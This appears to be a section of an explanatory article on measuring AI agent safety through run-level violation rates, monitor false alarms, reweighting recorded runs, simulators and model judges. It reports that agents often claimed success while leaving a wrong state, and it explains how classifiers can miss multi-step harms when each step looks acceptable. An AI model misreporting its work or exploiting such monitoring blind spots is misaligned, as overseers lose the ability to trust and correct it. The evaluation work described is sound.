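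How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart its task. Stopping a failing attempt early saves time, but stopping a good one means restarting and trying again. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the very start would do more harm than good if it also stopped more than 2.0–3.3% of good attempts. Every failure in their data ended in a timeout, so an early stop could save only time. If failures could destroy something valuable, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

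The chance that a classifier misses every bad action behind a harm depends on whether its misses are independent. Suppose it misses 10% of bad actions, and a particular harm requires five of them. If the misses are independent, it misses all five with probability 0.1^5, or 0.00001. If the same blind spot causes every miss, that probability is 0.1, which is 10,000 times as high.

Even partial overlap in the classifier's misses removes most of the protection. Suppose the classifier can't recognise 5% of harms at all, and independent misses on the rest bring its average miss rate to 10%. The chance that it misses all five actions is then about 5%. Shared blind spots are especially likely when each action looks acceptable by itself, as in the invoice example. An evaluator can measure them by running complete harmful sequences past the classifier and counting how many raise no alarm.

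### Reusing recorded runs

In principle, developers can estimate a new agent's violation rate from runs recorded with an old one by *reweighting* those runs. For each recorded action, they divide the new agent's probability of choosing it by the old agent's. They then multiply these ratios over the run to get its weight. A run that the new agent is twice as likely to produce as the old one counts twice.

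The weights average 1 but can vary enormously. Their *second moment*, which is the average of the squared weight, measures this variation and equals 1 if the two agents behave identically. Suppose the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses between them 66% to 34%. The second moment for that step is about 1.1. If the ratios at 100 steps are independent and each has a second moment of 1.1, the second moment for the whole run is

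1.1^100 ≈ 13,800.

Dividing the number of recorded runs by this figure, about 13,800, gives roughly the number of fresh runs that would be equally informative. Matching 300 fresh runs would therefore take about four million recordings. A few recordings would determine the result, because most would have almost no weight.

Reweighting works better for short runs or very small changes. In this example, the second moment is only 2.6 after ten steps. If the second moment per step were 1.001, the total would be about 1.1 after 100 steps. But reweighting can't reveal a violation that the old agent never committed. If the recordings contain no violations, the estimate for the new agent is zero, however dangerous it is.

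### Where per-action tests still help

Per-action tests are useful for debugging because labels on individual steps can locate the first mistake and show whether the agent misread a file or chose a bad command. A developer can't work out what to fix from a violation rate alone. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the original mistake occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the final failure, and in most of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model made these annotations. People had separately labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the original mistake within one step of theirs in 59% of those.

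They also suit absolute prohibitions, such as a rule that the agent must never send files outside the company. A tester can present thousands of situations that might lead the agent to break the rule. The result should still include the average number of violations per run in ordinary use, which depends on how often the agent reaches those situations.

The third use is cheap screening. A developer choosing among 50 versions of an agent can score them all on recorded situations, discard the worst, and spend the budget for complete runs on the rest. The earlier results on driving and desktop agents support this only when the versions are similar or the scoring allows for several sensible actions. It would be prudent to include a few low scorers in the complete runs to check whether the screening discards good agents.

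### Cost, simulators and judges

Testing complete runs is expensive, and branching multiplies the cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 128,340 simulated continuations to study two robot policies. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* says that monitoring an agent in use can cost about as much as running it, and recommends scaling the checks to the stakes, how reversible the agent's actions are, and how freely it can use its tools. For the filing assistant, the tester could branch only before deletions and permission changes, and test ordinary moves without branching.

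A second objection is that simulators are too tidy. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models in plain test environments and in matching ones with added hazards, such as faulty tools and hidden instructions. Unintended damage occurred in 1.5% of runs in the plain environments and 20.0% of runs with all the hazards together. One type of hazard was enough to cause most of this increase, producing damage in 25.2% of runs by itself. But 18.9% of the failures in the combined environments did not appear in any matching run with a single hazard. In most runs that ended in a wrong state, the agent still reported success, so a tester can't rely on its account.

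A simulator's violation rate applies to real use only as far as its tasks and faults resemble real ones, so a simulator is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. Developers can check how well the rate applies by comparing the simulated hazard with incidents in a limited release, where the assistant can access only backed-up files.

The third objection is that judges can be too lenient. Fan and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested labeled steps correct too readily and often failed to distinguish harmless exploration from mistakes. This bias affects the upper bound on the violation rate as well as the average. If a judge catches only 80% of violating runs and flags none of 300, the bound rises from about 1% to 1.2%.

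False alarms can distort the rate even more when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of clean runs. It will flag about 2.8% of all runs, and most of the flags will be wrong. If the tester knows both error rates from a sample that people have checked, they can recover the true figure:

(0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01.

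The correction needs enough human-checked violations to estimate the 80%, and these are hard to get when violations are rare. Damaged-state tests and deliberately difficult tasks can supply more, but those violations may be easier or harder for a judge to recognise than the ones in ordinary use.

An evaluator can judge a run correctly and still blame the wrong part of the system for its failure. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs in a widely used collection and found that 26 had crashed when a content filter blocked a request to the model. In 25 of these, the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Evaluators should count such crashes separately, because a different harness might remove the failure or replace it with another.

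### What evaluators publish

Run-level rates are already common in research on agent safety. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports the share of runs in which the agent calls a forbidden tool and the share that a language model judge labels unsafe. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for how often a human intervenes per run and per step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining outcome measures with process measures, such as broken constraints, when deciding whether to release an agent.

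Readers need to check what each percentage is a share of. *ATBench* measures how accurately judges classify finished runs, so its scores aren't estimates of how often agents misbehave. In *SafeManip* (2026), a test of simulated robots, exposure to unsafe states falls on longer tasks when divided by the number of events that trigger a safety check, but not when measured as a share of the time steps in each run. Longer tasks trigger more checks, so the first measure can improve while the robot spends just as much of its time in unsafe states.

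A violation rate also means little without the number and length of the runs used to measure it. Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a document that describes its tests and known risks. For the filing assistant, a useful entry would be: "300 runs on 300 different tasks, 100 actions each, fixed checks plus a human review of every deletion, no violations, 95% upper bound 1% per run." The entry would also include results from damaged file stores and state that no run was long enough for the harness to summarise the history. A user planning a job of 1,000 actions would then know that the 1% bound does not apply to that job.
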